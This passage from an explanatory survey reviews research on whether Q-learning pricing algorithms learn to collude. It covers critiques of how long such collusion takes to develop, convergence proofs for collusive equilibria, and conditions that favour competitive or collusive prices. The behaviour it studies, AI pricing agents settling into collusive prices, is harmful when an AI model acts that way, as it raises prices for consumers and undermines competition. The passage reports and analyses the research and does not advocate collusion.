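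Later work has questioned how far the simulations apply to real markets. According to Martucci and colleagues, den Boer and others argued in a 2026 paper that the collusion Calvano and colleagues found takes implausibly long to develop. The 250,000 random picks made during exploration would alone take almost 700 years for a shop that changed its price once a day, though only about six months for software that changed prices every minute. Den Boer and Meylahn also argued in 2024 that researchers have yet to define algorithmic collusion properly.

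Other recent results concern which outcomes are possible in principle. Martucci and colleagues report that Askenazi-Golan and others (2026) proved that Q-learners converge to certain equilibria of a repeated game, including a wide range of potentially collusive ones, if they start close enough to them. The size of the set of suitable starting points remains an open problem. Possnig (2026) derives conditions on the market, and on what firms can observe about each other, under which learning leads to competitive or to collusive prices. The Prisoner's Dilemma analysis by Martucci and colleagues gives explicit bounds on how likely each equilibrium is, but only for a game with two actions and two states, which is much smaller than a game between two firms with 15 prices each.
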